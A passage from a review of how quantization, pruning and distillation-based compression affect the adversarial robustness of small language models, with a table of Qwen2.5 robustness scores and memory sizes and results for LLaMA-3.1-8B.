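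Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to compression, concluding in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* that quantizing a larger model gives a more trustworthy small model than training one from scratch. Their robustness score averages several tests, some using adversarial text and others unfamiliar kinds of input. The table shows their scores for the Qwen2.5 family and the memory needed for the weights, calculated from the nominal model sizes. Ranges cover the different compression methods.

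| Model | Memory for the weights | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, dense | 1.0 GB | 62.4 |
| 1.5 billion, 4-bit | 0.75 GB | 67.3–68.6 |
| 1.5 billion, dense | 3.0 GB | 69.4 |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 67.7–68.1 |
| 3 billion, dense | 6.0 GB | 68.8 |
| 7 billion, pruned by half | 7.0 GB, plus positions | 53.4–61.0 |

The first two rows support their conclusion, since the quantized model is five to six points more robust and takes less memory. But they tested it only against models of about half a billion parameters. At around 3 GB, the dense 1.5-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than the quantized 7-billion-parameter one. Above half a billion parameters, size hardly affects this score.

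Pruning does much worse. All six pruned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model score below the dense model with half a billion parameters. The dense model has about a seventh as many non-zero weights, assuming the two unstructured versions lost half their weights, as the other four did. The lack of retraining probably explains much of the gap, since robust ResNets also failed when Ye and colleagues pruned them without retraining.

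*UniComp* (2026) includes Minitron, which removes half of a model and then retrains it by distillation to recover its abilities. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 44.2 on an adversarial test before compression, 40.1 after Minitron removed layers, and 36.4 after it removed width. The model scored 40.9 after SparseGPT, which prunes half of the individual weights without retraining, and between 42.3 and 48.1 after three quantization methods. Retraining therefore did not restore the lost robustness, but it used ordinary text. In the image experiments, ordinary fine-tuning did not restore the robustness of the pruned VGG-16 either, while adversarial fine-tuning did.
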